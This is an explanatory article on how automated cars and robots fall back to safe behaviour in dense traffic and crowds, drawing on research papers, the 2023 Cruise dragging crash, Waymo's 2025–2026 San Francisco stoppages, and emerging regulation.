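For a car that brakes in its lane, this ground is the road it covers while stopping, plus a strip on each side from which someone could walk into its path. If the car is 2 m wide, stops within s metres and takes t seconds to do so, the area is

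A = s × (2 + 4t)

because people on either side can each cover 2t metres. At 8 m/s this gives 7.7 × 8.5 ≈ 66 m², and at 2 m/s it gives 0.93 × 4.5 ≈ 4.2 m². The chance that nobody is standing in the area is e^(−ρA).

| Speed | Clear area needed | 0.01 people per m² | 0.05 per m² | 0.2 per m² | 0.55 per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 66 m² | 52% | 4% | almost never | almost never |
| 4 m/s | 15 m² | 86% | 48% | 5% | almost never |
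| 2 m/s | 4.2 m² | 96% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| 1 m/s | 1.5 m² | 99% | 93% | 74% | 44% |

Slowing down helps because it makes the area both shorter and narrower. Halving the speed from 8 to 4 m/s cuts the area by more than three quarters. But with one person per 5 m², the area is clear less than half the time even at walking pace.

These chances apply to a single moment. To drive 100 m at a steady 8 m/s, the car needs a total area of about 920 m² to be clear of people. At 0.01 people per m², that area contains nine people on average, and the chance that it is empty is about one in 10,000. The car would have to slow down at least once on almost every 100 m stretch.

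The calculation is rough, and most of its simplifications make the car look worse than it would be:

- Real people often walk in groups, which leaves larger gaps between them. If everyone walked in close pairs, the 52% in the first row would rise to about 72%.
- It lets people reach 2 m/s instantly. With the Munich group's limit of 0.6 m/s² for people who start from standstill, the area at 8 m/s shrinks to 28 m² and the chance rises to 76%.
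- It ignores traffic rules, which let the Munich software assume that most people on the pavement will stay there.
- The rectangle includes people who could reach the car's path only after it has passed. On the other hand, it omits people just beyond the stopping point who could walk towards the car.

*EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated mobile robot that could not keep its distance from people at similarly low densities. It crossed a factory floor among up to 50 walking people. With ten people, or about 0.008 per m², it stayed roughly a metre away from everyone and had no collisions. Above about 0.016 per m², or one person per 60 m², no route stayed 1.2 m clear of everybody, so the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. With 50 people, it had about 2.5 collisions per run. A monitor would have blocked those close passes, and the robot would have stood still much of the time.

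### Fallbacks that fail together

A vehicle can swerve only if another lane is free. When Pek and Althoff's software plans a lane change, it must also leave room for vehicles approaching from behind in the new lane.

If every car in a lane keeps exactly the safe gap, another car cannot move in and have a safe gap both in front and behind. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, cars at 14 m/s kept a safe gap of 18.7 m. A car 4.5 m long would therefore need 18.7 + 4.5 + 18.7 = 41.9 m between two vehicles, but only 18.7 m is available. The car might physically fit, but the guarantee would no longer cover it or the driver behind.

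Dense traffic weakens the case for a larger library of fallback policies. Suppose braking and swerving each fail in 10% of situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in only 1%. In dense traffic the failures tend to coincide, because the vehicles that leave no room to brake also fill the lanes on either side. In the worst case, both fail in the same 10% of situations. Adding a policy never shrinks the certified region, but the new policy may fail in the same situations as the existing ones.

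### The drivers behind

Many guarantees leave out vehicles behind the car. Pek and Althoff's software ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, since the law requires them to keep their distance. *Argus* (2025), which describes a monitor for learned driving systems, proves that its fallback will not hit the vehicle ahead or stall, but the proof does not cover being hit from behind.

Suppose the example car brakes at 6 m/s² from 8 m/s. A driver following 6 m behind at the same speed takes one second to react, then also brakes at 6 m/s². The driver would need a gap of 8 m to stop in time, so they hit the car at about 4.9 m/s (18 km/h). If the car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below 3 m.

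But gentler braking needs 13.1 m of room ahead instead of 7.7 m, and takes 3 s instead of 1.6 s. Pedestrians then have more time to walk into the car's path, so the area that must be clear grows from 66 to about 181 m². With 0.01 pedestrians per m², the chance that it is empty falls from 52% to 16%. On a street with both close traffic and pedestrians, a fallback that brakes more gently for the sake of the driver behind therefore requires the car to drive more slowly.

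Designs that intervene at the last possible moment make this problem worse, since they leave only the hardest stop.

### The freezing problem

Crowds caused planning problems for robots well before they did for robotaxis. When a robot's surroundings become too complex, its planner finds no safe way forward, so the robot stays put or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

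The obvious suspect is uncertainty. A simple motion model becomes less certain about a person's position with every second it looks ahead, so the region to avoid keeps growing. Other researchers had therefore built better models of how people walk, or had capped the uncertainty artificially. Trautman and Krause claimed that neither would cure freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the reasoning in more detail, and it comes down to three steps:

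1. Give the planner a perfect forecast of the path that each person will take. No planner with a worse forecast can expect to do better.
2. In some crowds, even these exact paths leave no gap. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot is a common case.
3. A planner that treats the paths as fixed must then stop or go around, however good its forecast is.

The "perfect" forecast in this argument predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot had no effect on it. But people in the row would often move apart to let the robot through, as they do for each other. Trautman calls this joint collision avoidance. A forecast that included this behavior would show a gap opening, but the forecast would also depend on what the robot did next, so the software can't finish predicting before it starts planning.

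Trautman's solution predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. The software scores each combination of paths by how plausible every path is on its own. For each pair of road users at each moment, it then multiplies the score by

1 − α e^(−d/(2h²))

where d is the distance between them, h sets how much room they want, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. With distances in metres, α = 1 and h = 0.5, the factor is 0.86 at a distance of 1 m but only 0.33 at 20 cm. Combinations in which two paths nearly touch therefore score badly, and the best one often has both the person and the robot bending their paths a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, measures again and repeats the calculation.

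Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 completed runs, a robot about as tall as a child had to cross 6 m of floor among ordinary customers. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

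| Who or what steered | How it treated people | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | Predicted each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Cooperative planner | Predicted everyone together, with one known goal per person | 28% of 89 |
| Cooperative planner with several goals | Also allowed for uncertainty about where people were heading | 19% of 108 |
| Reactive planner | Drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe | None |
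| Human with a remote control | Used their own judgement | None of 85 |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in more than half its runs at densities of 0.3 people per m² and above. It often moved slowly along the walls to avoid the crowd, but its steering was not precise enough to do this safely.

Of these, the reactive planner is most like a monitored car. It predicted people's movements over the half second that the robot needed to stop, and rejected any speed with too high a risk of collision. It was always safe, but its trips became disproportionately longer as the crowd grew, and above 0.55 people per m² it stopped moving forward.

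The trials support the claim that a robot needs to count on cooperation to get through a crowd, but they do not show that a car can safely assume it. The best cooperative planner still needed an emergency stop in about one run in five, and a car that misjudges a person does far more harm than a slow robot. A safety proof that assumed people make way would not cover anyone who was looking at a phone or standing still.

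A car's nominal planner can assume that people will cooperate even if its monitor does not. The planner could then edge the car forward on the assumption that people will move aside, but the monitor would brake whenever they had not yet moved.

Stopping can also make the crowd denser. Caltech reports Trautman's observation that people mostly ignore a robot that moves with purpose but start to harass it once it pauses. A crowd may then gather, and the robot cannot set off again. A prediction made before the stop does not include this reaction. Soni and Fox link freezing to the game of chicken described earlier, saying that once people know a robot always yields, it may freeze at densities it could previously move through.

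### Slow long before it stops

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that we miss most of the freezing problem if we think it happens only in packed crowds. They cite earlier trials in which performance had already become three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per m², while the robot came to a complete stop only at 0.55. One of their examples of overcautious behaviour is an automated car that creeps across an intersection.

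Another proposed cause is the way the software models other people's behavior. In one example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is just wide enough for both. A robot that predicts the pedestrian's path before planning its own predicts that the pedestrian will walk through the middle, so it dodges. A robot that plans both paths together, but assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to make room never changes, predicts that the pedestrian will rush through the gap, so it rushes too. The two pass through side by side only when the software lets this willingness change from moment to moment.

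Sun and colleagues conclude that modelling this change is necessary, but their evidence is one illustrative simulation, which they call anecdotal. The observation about slowing down is better supported, and it fits the density table, where the chance of a clear area declines steadily instead of dropping at one threshold.

A robot can avoid some freezing without help from people. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe one method in *Frozone*. It predicts which pedestrians are about to close in on the robot, draws a zone around their future positions and steers the robot around it early. They report more than 80% less freezing than with earlier methods, but acknowledge that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid entirely unless people cooperate. A car would benefit less because it can't leave the road to go around a group.

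It is hard to say at what density the newer methods fail. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests at densities higher than those in training.

### A replayed drive through Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff provide a rare count of how often a monitor would intervene in dense traffic. On a Wednesday afternoon in March 2019, a person drove a BMW four times along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The researchers then ran the recordings through their monitor, which treated the driver's inputs as if they came from a nominal planner.

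The researchers report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of the monitor's 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. They then examined each failure by hand.

| Reason the check failed | Number | Intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
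| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

Forty-seven interventions were justified and 54 were not. The most common unjustified kind occurred because the software had no right-of-way rules. It had to expect other cars to turn in front of the BMW, so its predictions for nearby vehicles filled the road. Engineers can add those rules and repair the solver, so a later version should do better.

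The table counts checks, which ran four or five times a second, so one event could cause several failures. All seven map failures came from one vehicle that turned into a parking area, and the three pedestrian failures appear to come from one person. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed this immediately.

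The low rate is weak evidence about crowds, because Pek and Althoff use "dense traffic" to mean vehicles, and the BMW had right of way along most of the route. Since this was a replay, the monitor never braked the car, so no driver behind had to respond to a sudden stop and nobody could cut in front of a car that hesitated. The 26 failures for following too closely also suggest that an automated car would have kept longer gaps than the human driver from the start.

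### When several monitored cars meet

Suppose two automated cars reach a junction without traffic lights at the same moment. Each car's monitor stops it because the other car might drive on. Once both have stopped, each monitor keeps its car waiting because the other might still set off. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it happens even though neither monitor has broken its guarantee.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSafe*, move the decision to a computer at the roadside that supervises all the automated cars nearby:

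1. Each car sends the computer its position, its planned trajectory and a summary of what its sensors detect.
2. The computer predicts everyone's movements over the next three seconds and looks for collisions, ignored stop signals, cars that stand still for no reason, and deadlocks. To find a deadlock, it works out who is waiting for whom and looks for a closed loop.
3. For each car in danger, it generates several possible trajectories, always including one that simply brakes.
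4. It searches for the best combination in which no two trajectories conflict. The car that would reach the shared stretch of road first gets priority, and the computer remembers this so that the cars don't keep changing places.
5. It sends the chosen trajectories to the cars in danger. The others continue with their own planners.

The researchers tested CoSafe in the CARLA simulator on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars as well as ordinary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They also tested Argus, which monitors each car separately, with three of the driving systems.

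| Driving system | Collisions: no monitor | Argus | CoSafe | Deadlocks: no monitor | Argus | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

Separate monitors prevented most collisions for cars running UniAD and VAD and about half for cars running TCP, but increased deadlocks with all three. Argus's proof rules out stalling for a single car, but it doesn't determine which of two cars should go first. Across all seven driving systems in the study, CoSafe reduced violations by 87.8% and deadlocks by 67.9%.

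Another test shows that sharing information is not enough if the cars' trajectories are not coordinated. The researchers kept the roadside computer's view of the whole scene but had it choose the best trajectory for each endangered car separately. With TCP, collisions rose to 82, nearly four times as many as with no monitor, because trajectories that were sensible on their own conflicted with each other.

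CoSafe did not eliminate deadlocks, and VAD had more of them with CoSafe than with no monitor. When cars were already too close for any forward trajectory to work, the computer could only stop them all because it could not make them reverse. Late messages also weakened CoSafe. With a half-second delay, TCP had six collisions instead of two.

CoSafe also guarantees less than the monitors described earlier. It checks trajectories against the movements it predicts for other road users, not against everything they might do, so it depends on accurate predictions. Manufacturers would also have to let a roadside computer override their cars. CoSafe would have far less to coordinate on a street full of pedestrians, because they don't send it their plans and it can't tell them to wait.

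## How have fallbacks worked on real streets?

In three incidents in San Francisco, driverless cars could not continue driving normally. In 2023 a Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still, and Waymo cars blocked other people by stopping in 2025 and 2026. Public accounts describe what the cars did but seldom which part of the software caused it, so "fallback" here means anything a car did in place of normal driving.

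### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs these events from the investigation report that Cruise commissioned.

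| Time from impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 2.5 m/s |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 6.0 m/s |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 7.9 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead | 8.2 m/s |
| −0.41 s | The car's collision checker predicts a collision | not stated |
| −0.25 s | The software sends steering and braking commands | 8.5 m/s |
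| 0 s | The car hits her | 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 s | The car stops on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over | up to 3.4 m/s |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 |

According to the technical part of the report, braking at −0.78 s would have avoided contact. The margin was thin enough that the example car from earlier sections, which needs 8.1 m to stop from 8.2 m/s, would still have hit someone 6.6 m ahead at about half that speed. Cruise's collision checker raised its alarm 0.37 s after the last moment when braking could have prevented contact.

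The car had an easier chance to stop two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The Cruise car was still more than 20 m from the place where it later hit her, and the example car could have stopped with about 15 m to spare. But the software did not treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down. Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian already crossed at −4.8 s, but it did not consider that the two might collide. In the terms of a safety proof, Cruise staff had left such an event out of the behaviour assumptions. They later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through one an "insane hypothetical".

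The worst decision was to pull over to the kerb after the car had stopped. The right choice was the other available fallback, staying still. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it started the pull-over 0.05 s after the car came to rest. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m).

The right policy here was to stay still. It was already in the policy library, but the software failed to select it, so a larger library would not have helped. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is in the way, and the software had lost track of the person who was. The car's body hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move, whereas staying still required neither an accurate map nor knowledge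 of where she was.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian only because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip. The software misclassified the slip as a fault in the car's motion and gradually stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks a lane. If, to use invented numbers, one collision in 1,000 left somebody under the car and each wait lasted 30 seconds, cars would block lanes for a little over eight hours in total, across 1,000 collisions, to prevent one dragging.

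Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets in the months before the crash, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of this pushed the company's designers to favour pulling over.

### The blackout of December 2025

Waymo's cars had problems in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a person to confirm that it may proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer.

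This worked for several hours. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and the staff fell behind. Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

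In more than 96% of these 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It gave no figure for a normal day, so nobody outside the company can tell how many stops the blackout caused.

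The city's records give a rough comparison. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the Saturday before. The agency expects that its staff missed many others, because they had more urgent work. Some of the incidents were serious:

- A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
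- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later.
- At the substation fire itself, firefighters had to move a Waymo out of the way before more crews could get in.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its robotaxi service, because suspending it does not clear the cars already on the street.

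### Why a fallback that needs people fails all at once

A car that waits for confirmation relies on a person to decide when it may resume normal driving. That person can recognise things the software cannot, but can help only one car at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants serve 800 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. The table shows how many cars stand still on average, depending on how many requests the fleet would send if all its cars were moving.

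| Requests per minute | Cars standing still | How long each one stands |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 minutes |
| 50 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 480 | 12 minutes |

In the first row, more than half the assistants are idle and a car almost never has to wait. Tripling the number of requests leaves 20 times as many cars stopped. The queue stops growing at that point only because a waiting car sends no further requests. In real traffic, waiting cars also get in the way of others, which may then need help too.

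Doubling the staff to 40 would cut the 160 cars in the second row to about 24. But on a normal day 32 of the 40 would have nothing to do, so a company has little reason to employ them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, and the assistants also had to serve other cities.

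Remote staff can keep up on normal days because cars need help at different times. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, much as a packed street can make braking and swerving fail together. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the software's response to the dark signals, which it recognised, but engineers had also designed the cars to wait indefinitely for an answer.

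In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers other explanations. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspects that companies manage the queue of requests badly, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff free the cars matters. A system that handles each request separately could spend time on a car that is still blocked in.

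Waymo has since removed the need for most of these requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told a city hearing that it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so one human decision replaces hundreds of identical ones. Cars that come to a dark signal then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, but both changes are specific to that cause.

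### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

The next mass stoppage had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for Fourth of July fireworks launched from the closed Golden Gate Bridge. When the crowd left, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo said that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its vehicles.

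Some Waymos made a traffic jam in San Francisco worse. Witnesses saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and staff and firefighters needed several hours to get them out, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the congestion alone is not evidence of a bad fallback.

The empty batteries show that a car can lose the ability to drive during a stable stop. A stopped car with its brakes on stays in the monitor's safe set, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep using electricity. If these draw 3 kW, a car with 6 kWh left will have an empty battery after two hours. It is no more likely to hit anyone than before, but it can't move when the road clears. As in Tsai and Hariri's mission tests, a monitor that checks only for collisions would not detect the difference.

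Remote assistance may again have been a bottleneck. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once anyway. It is unclear from the reports how many of the cars lost their connection.

Emergency crews can also take over a stopped car and drive it away, but this may have failed as well. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". The letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), does not give the number of cars affected.

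One Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework that evening, and another car, which was empty, caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either case.

### How often the cars injure people

These few incidents are weak evidence about a fleet's overall safety. The main evidence comes from Waymo itself. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the city hearing in March, a Waymo representative said that crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 88% rarer in San Francisco, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

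Waymo counts all crashes involving its cars per million miles, regardless of fault. It compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, based on police crash records and traffic counts. Counting every crash is a strength because nobody has to decide who caused it, and the total includes cases where a human driver hits a stopped Waymo. The human estimate is the weaker part of the comparison because many minor crashes never reach the police, so analysts have to correct for them. Robotaxis may also drive on easier or harder streets than the average driver.

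An error in the benchmark would have to be very large to account for the whole 82% difference. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. Deaths are harder to compare because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three, too few for a reliable comparison.

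The comparison covers all driving, and most of a robotaxi's miles involve no emergency. The low crash rate therefore doesn't show that the fallbacks are good, because a planner that seldom needs them would produce it too. The figures also leave out harm without a crash, such as the late ambulance and attacks on passengers in cars that people have blocked. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that similarly contrasts fewer serious crashes with new trouble for emergency services.

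### What companies publish and what they withhold

Companies have published more about their remote staff than about the software that decides when to call them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number of assistants and the typical one-way delay of their connection, about 0.15 s from centres in the United States and 0.25 s from those abroad. Waymo says assistants advise the car and never steer it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle.

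The most useful number would be how often remote staff intervene, but Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies for it and none provided it. All seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo. If a car can accept bad advice, its safety also depends on the person giving that advice, whom no proof about the monitor covers.

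Waymo at first treated the number of stops during the blackout as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference with the regulator in January 2026, the company's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but it still claims the same data in its quarterly reports is confidential, so the city can't see where the cars stopped or for how long. In March, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

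Cruise staff did not point out to regulators that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian in a crash, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. The report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event to regulators, but connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it. California suspended the company's permit three weeks after the crash.

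To judge a fallback design, an outsider would need to know which policies the car has, how it chooses between them, and how often each one runs. Smith, who studies automated driving, writes that he does not know what a Waymo does while it waits for remote assistance. That behavior affects how the car should be classified. On the industry's scale, a level 3 car relies on a person to take over, while a level 4 car reaches a safe state without human help. Smith writes that a car is arguably level 3 if it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

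### What the rules require

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring its cars once they are on the road. The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026 because UN vehicle regulations take effect no sooner than six months after countries receive formal notice.

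The regulation requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and any backup systems. In one table, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such documents. A later amendment to the table added limits on deceleration. The new wording is more accurate, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Smith regrets the change of name. He has campaigned for years to add a lower limit to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify.

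ISO 23793 is a voluntary standard for fallback manoeuvres. Its first part, published in 2024, sets out a general framework and covers the two simplest types. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it follows the lane while braking. The first part does not cover pulling over, the manoeuvre that went wrong in the Cruise crash.

California's rules matter most for the cars in these incidents. When the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018, it defined the minimal risk condition as a low-risk state that the car enters automatically when its driving system fails. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a broad revision on 28 April 2026. Much of what is new concerns the time after a car has stopped:

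- Companies have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order cars to stay out of an emergency area, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports.
- Each company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to remove a car from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and the state may limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists these powers.

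The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the gridlock in the Presidio. Lurie argued in his letter that state rules still did not deal adequately with major events. In November, the state ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

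The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet, but the road safety regulator NHTSA is developing one. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and junctions, as Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

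## Which further policies would crowded streets need?

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 publicly reported incidents with automated vehicles, one of which was a delivery robot. In seven, the vehicle stopped where it obstructed traffic or emergency crews, and in the other four it moved when it should have stayed where it was. A policy library with only braking and pulling over would not solve most of these cases.

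Eight further policies could help. Researchers have built policies for slowing early, creeping, reversing and coordinating with other cars, mostly in simulation. Rules or proposals exist for holding still after contact and for making room for emergency vehicles. Nobody seems to have published a design for clearing a junction before stopping or for leaving a hostile crowd, so the descriptions of those two below are inferred from incidents.

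### Slow down before anyone appears

Suppose the example car is about to pass a gap between parked vans where someone could be hidden. It needs 7.7 m to stop from 8 m/s, but only 2.5 m from 4 m/s. Slowing gently from 8 to 4 m/s, at 1.5 m/s², takes 16 m, so the car has to start before there is anyone to react to. A monitor that intervenes at the last moment would either act too late or brake hard for an empty gap.

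Zheng and colleagues call the alternative proactive planning. The planner computes two plans, one that drives on if the gap is empty and one that stops if somebody is there. Both must begin with the same commands because the car can't yet tell whether anyone is there. The car must drive this shared stretch slowly enough to be able to stop, so it slows down even if a pedestrian is unlikely. The review describes a planner by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova that uses reachable sets to guarantee that the car can stop, without assuming that someone is always there.

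The proof has to cover every hidden spot from which a person could reach the car's path. If each spot may be empty or occupied, ten spots give 1,024 combinations, so planners have to leave some out, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. The policy also creates a hazard behind the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, on a recall of Cruise cars, warns that unexpected braking may lead a close-following road user to hit the car.

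### Creep forward while able to stop at once

A car could start to creep when people keep crossing in front of it or when it can't see past an obstacle. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that plans recovery manoeuvres during the drive, including a creep at 0.5 to 2 m/s that lasts 1.5 s by default.

A guarantee requires the car to be at rest before anyone reaches it. At 0.5 m/s, the example car stops in 0.17 m and 0.38 s. Someone walking towards it at 2 m/s covers 0.77 m in that time, so the car needs about 0.94 m of clear space. If the car is travelling at 2 m/s, it needs 2.2 m. A creeping car can therefore get through a loose crowd, but not past people within arm's reach.

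The car could get closer to people if the proof assumed that anyone standing still will stay still. AutoAgent0's checks make this assumption, which fails as soon as someone takes a step. Creeping forward also pressures people who can't easily move away, and the car could roll onto someone who has fallen too close for its sensors to detect.

### Hold still after any contact

After a collision or possible collision, the car stays where it is until someone or something has confirmed that the space underneath is clear. It is easy to verify that the car is staying still, but difficult to decide when it may move again, since its sensors may not see under it. A camera beneath the car or a person at the scene could check the space.

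Cruise's cars already had a version of this policy. According to NHTSA's recall report, one subsystem detected collisions and determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still. NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that the response could be wrong after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, review the rules on when a stopped car may set off again. In the EU, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. It is unclear whether either rule would have prevented the dragging, because the Cruise car was still trying to reach its final stopping place.

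A car that holds still after a collision can block a lane and be hit again. It can also leave a person pinned, so rescuers need a quick way to lift the car or take control and move it.

### Clear a junction before stopping

If a fault occurs while the car is in a junction or on tram tracks, the car could drive on to the first place where it is out of the way. The proof has to show that the car can get there without a collision and has room to stop there.

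Clearing a junction takes much longer than braking. A 4.5 m car has to travel 19.5 m to clear a 15 m wide junction, which takes 4.9 s at 4 m/s, whereas the example car can stop from that speed in about a second. The sensors have to keep working, and other people have to keep behaving as assumed, for about five times as long. The policy is therefore suitable only if the fault has left steering, braking and perception intact.

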